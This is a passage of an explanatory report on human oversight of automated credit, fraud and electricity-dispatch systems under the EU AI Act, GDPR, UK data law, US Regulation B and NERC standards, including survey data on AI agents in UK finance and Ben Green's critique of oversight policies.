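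Article 14 concerns design. A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

The automation-bias item is the weakest on the list because the overseer must only be able to remain aware of the bias, and the Act sets no limit on how often they may accept a wrong recommendation. A provider might try to meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual, but a loan officer could read it and still accept every recommendation, much as Citigroup's trader went ahead after receiving 711 warnings.

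Article 14 requires a separate human check of each result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Credit scoring has no such requirement, so the lender in the earlier example could keep deciding 87% of its applications by software, as long as its staff could monitor the system, reverse its decisions and stop it.

### Credit, fraud and capital models

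The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III.

Annex III includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. It leaves out models that rate companies, so it wouldn't cover most of the ratings Harding and Vasconcelos studied. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but a lender can't use that exemption for a credit score because the exemption doesn't cover profiling of individuals.

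A simple scorecard may also fall outside the AI Act's oversight duties, because it may not count as an AI system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some long-established methods and mention logistic regression among them. It is unclear how far this exclusion covers scorecards whose weights were fitted to past loans. If it does cover them, two banks making the same lending decisions could have different duties because one used logistic regression and the other used boosted trees.

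Annex III makes an exception for AI systems used to detect financial fraud. DLA Piper (2026) discusses how far this exception goes. A model that checks whether a loan applicant's payslip is forged clearly seems to detect fraud. But some lenders also look for applicants who never intend to repay, and a model for this may use much the same data as a probability-of-default model and lead the lender to refuse much the same people. If the label "fraud" were enough for the exception to apply, a lender could avoid the oversight duties by renaming part of its credit model.

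Under the draft guidelines, according to DLA Piper, the provider of a general-purpose language model may not be able to avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it markets the model for those uses elsewhere. This matters if a bank gives a chatbot an applicant's bank statements and asks whether the applicant can afford a loan.

Under the Act's recitals, models provided for by EU law to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. However, EU capital rules also require a bank to use its ratings when approving credit. A probability-of-default (PD) model used for both purposes on consumer loans is probably still high-risk because of its role in the lending decision.

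Annex III does not list market-risk models, because they estimate losses on a portfolio rather than score individuals. Their oversight falls under the Capital Requirements Regulation, which requires a risk-control unit independent of the traders. The managers who read the unit's daily reports must have enough authority to make traders reduce their positions. JPMorgan's managers had that kind of authority in January 2012 but raised the risk limits instead.

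### Is a dispatch optimiser a safety component?

For electricity, Annex III of the EU Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of supply. To be covered, a dispatch optimiser must first count as AI. The mixed-integer linear programming used in Britain's bulk dispatch probably doesn't, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude established optimisation methods. The Act does not govern dispatch in Great Britain, but operators in the EU use similar mathematics. A learned forecast that supplies the optimiser's inputs would more easily count as AI.

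The Act's definition of "safety component" includes a component that performs a safety function and one whose failure endangers people or property. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives examples from the Commission's draft. AI that monitors gas concentrations where there is a risk of explosion is a safety component, but AI that forecasts harvests is not.

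For critical infrastructure, a recital gives a narrower description, covering systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. A fire alarm in a data centre fits. Ordinary dispatch doesn't fit well, because its main task is to meet demand cheaply and a grid can't run without it.

But a bad dispatch could overload a line or leave too little reserve, which might be enough to meet the part of the definition about failure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* says that only the Act's own definition counts for regulated products. Dispatch software falls under Annex III instead, so the recital may matter more.

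A price-based optimiser probably doesn't count as a safety component, while a learned system that decides when to cut off customers to prevent a collapse probably does. The December 2023 fault supports this distinction, since it caused very expensive batteries to be selected but did not endanger anyone. The Smith Institute's reserve model is harder to classify. It only recommends an amount of reserve, but if it regularly recommended too little, a power-station failure could lead to power cuts.

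Under-frequency relays protect the grid more directly than any of these systems, but they follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, so they are not AI and the Act's oversight duties do not apply to them.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU published it on 24 July 2026 and it took effect three days later. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates:

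- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring and safety components in electricity supply
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Lenders therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 14. Under the Act's transitional rule, a private company's older system is covered only once its design changes significantly, so a bank that puts a credit model into use in November 2027 could keep it exempt for some time. Replacing a scorecard with boosted trees would surely count as a significant change, but updating the weights each year might not.

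The Commission published the draft classification guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When is a score itself the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

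An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A lender might try to avoid these requirements by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it would not disclose how it weighted her data and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

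The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Without this ruling, neither company might have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". If loan officers follow the score in 995 of 1,000 cases, the score seems to decide the outcome. At the American bank, managers changed well over a third of the scorecard's grade 9 ratings. But officers who investigate every case carefully will also agree often with a good model, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the score decides. Knowing what else they looked at and how long they spent on each case would be more informative.

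Article 22 gives customers less protection in fraud screening. A declined card purchase is probably not significant enough for the article to apply, since the shopper can usually pay another way. An automatic freeze that stops someone from paying rent probably is, and that customer should be able to reach a person even though the AI Act's high-risk list excludes fraud detection.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for consumer loans. Consumers can ask for human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if an employee made the final decision. They can also have the assessment explained, give their own view and request a review.

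### What must the explanation contain?

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that her finances were not good enough. She asked how the check had worked.

The court decided that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. One acceptable way is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

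The applicant in the earlier scorecard had missed a payment and had a PD of 15.4%. The bank could tell her that without the missed payment her PD would have been 7.6%, so the software would have sent her application to a person instead of refusing it. This would be much more useful to her than the formula. With boosted trees, the bank would have to rerun the calculation with her data, because the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else in her file.

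The court ruled that protecting trade secrets, which companies often cite, is not an automatic reason to refuse an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

### Britain since the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026.

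British organisations no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate most significant decisions. A lender can rely on its own legitimate interests instead, provided they outweigh the applicant's. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The lender must still tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

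The new articles also define an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Routinely signing off on a score therefore should not count, but the government can make regulations about what does.

The 2025 Act lists "recognised" legitimate interests, including crime prevention, that an organisation can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. This exemption doesn't cover significant decisions that software makes alone. A bank fraud team that wants to freeze accounts automatically therefore has to weigh those interests, but it may not have to if staff are meaningfully involved in each freeze.

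### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have to explain refusals whether a person or a machine made them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify a consumer of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

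The official commentary to the regulation applies this to the referral band. If the software refuses an applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the score sends the case to an employee who then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review. An employee who refused an applicant on a gut feeling alone would have trouble writing a lawful notice. This is a useful safeguard against the refusals described to Züger and colleagues.

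The commentary also requires lenders to give the actual reason for a refusal, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. A lender that uses a complex model therefore has to know which factors mattered for each person it refuses, and can't choose the most plausible ones from a standard list.

Regulation B does not give applicants a right to human review or require lenders to state in the notice what would have changed the result. An applicant who gets the reason "missed payment" can correct a mistake in the credit file or apply elsewhere, but can't require the lender to consider an explanation.

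### Certified operators on the grid

Grid rules instead regulate the people in the control room. NERC's standard PER-003 requires the organisations that balance and run the North American grid to staff their real-time desks with certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through further training. PER-005 also requires training for their particular tasks, which must include emergency practice on simulators at organisations responsible for certain critical limits. Bainbridge recommended similar practice for people who rarely control a process by hand.

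Another standard, TOP-001, requires the organisation that balances an area to act to keep it reliable, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. Generators and others must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. Operators must also have the authority to approve planned outages of their own monitoring and control equipment, so the IT department must ask them before switching off an alarm system for maintenance.

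NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. When an instruction is spoken, NERC's communication standard requires the recipient to repeat the message and the operator to confirm it. When software sends 50 instructions in a batch, the sender's computer can check that each message arrived, but there is no equivalent exchange in which someone might notice a mistake.

EU rules similarly require transmission system operators to train and certify their control-room staff. These rules applied in Spain before the Iberian blackout, but control-room staff had at most 84 seconds to respond in the final sequence, regardless of their training and certification.

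### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey of AI in British finance on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full version with questions about AI agents. Among these 105 firms:

- 80% used agents for decision support
- 46% had agents that carried out actions within preset rules
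- 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm could have several kinds. The last figure is about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year.

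The Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, measured autonomy by use case, whereas the figures above count firms. Its 118 respondents reported that 55% of their AI use cases had "some degree of automated decision-making". Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning they were designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

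The 2% figure in both surveys therefore doesn't show that autonomy stayed the same. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that the results describe only the participating firms.

Neither figure measures the share of decisions that a person sees. Suppose a bank has 50 AI use cases. One is fully autonomous and approves or declines a million card payments a day, while the other 49 each help staff with 100 tasks a day. The autonomous system is 2% of the use cases but makes more than 99% of the decisions. The bank might also class its card system as semi-autonomous because staff review a few payments, even though nobody looks at the rest.

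In the full survey, 94% of firms had AI policies, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) concludes that controls were stronger before firms put a system into use than afterwards. This is worrying because a fraud or credit model can pass its tests and then get worse as criminals' behaviour or the economy changes.

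Firms also understood bought-in systems much less well than their own. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for the most important outside systems. A loan officer at such a bank may find it hard to understand what the system can and can't do, which is the first item on Article 14's list.

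In late 2025, firms at three Bank of England roundtables argued that AI agents make it harder to keep a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). This is reasonable for fast or numerous decisions, but about half of the surveyed firms did not report having monitoring.

The FCA has no separate AI law to enforce. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, which The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) summarises. The FCA expects human oversight, defined triggers for passing a case to someone more senior, and senior managers who are personally accountable. Its examples of poor practice include firms that added governance only after deployment or did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

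### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan School of Information, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that staff be able to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

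He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He then argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that employee is blamed instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

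The first step is too strong as a general claim about these sectors. Suppliers who could change credit limits with a slider reduced their payment defaults, probably because they had information about their customers that the model lacked. But the fraud experiments fit Green's description fairly well, since the analysts had only the information on a screen and did no better than a retrained model. The second step can hold even if overseers are useful, because it is enough that nobody has measured whether they help.

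One response is to test the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how a company or regulator could do this under the AI Act. A checklist takes little effort, but it might confirm only that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. An experiment can show whether overseers notice errors, but it takes time, and the result may no longer hold once the model, the screen or the team changes.

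For a lender, the extra work looks manageable. If it adds wrong recommendations on past cases to the 1,300 applications that staff read each month, at a rate of one in 50, it will have about 100 of them after four months. If staff catch 50, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to tell careful review from routine approval. The lender would also have to count how many correct recommendations staff reversed. A grid operator would need a simulator, because no one should plant errors in live dispatch.

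Green proposes that institutions justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, recommends the same approach for the AI Act.

The Act includes a small part of it. Before first using a high-risk system to score individuals' credit, a lender must assess the likely effects on their fundamental rights and describe its human oversight. The lender notifies an authority but doesn't need its approval, and doesn't have to prove that the oversight works.

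Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a bank's fraud department, because criminals would read the bank's published plan. A financial supervisor could approve the plan instead, just as it already decides whether a bank may use an internal capital model. The ECB also expects banks to test whether overrides made their ratings more accurate. If supervisors required the same test for lending decisions and account freezes, a bank could no longer defend a poor model merely by saying that an employee made the final decision.
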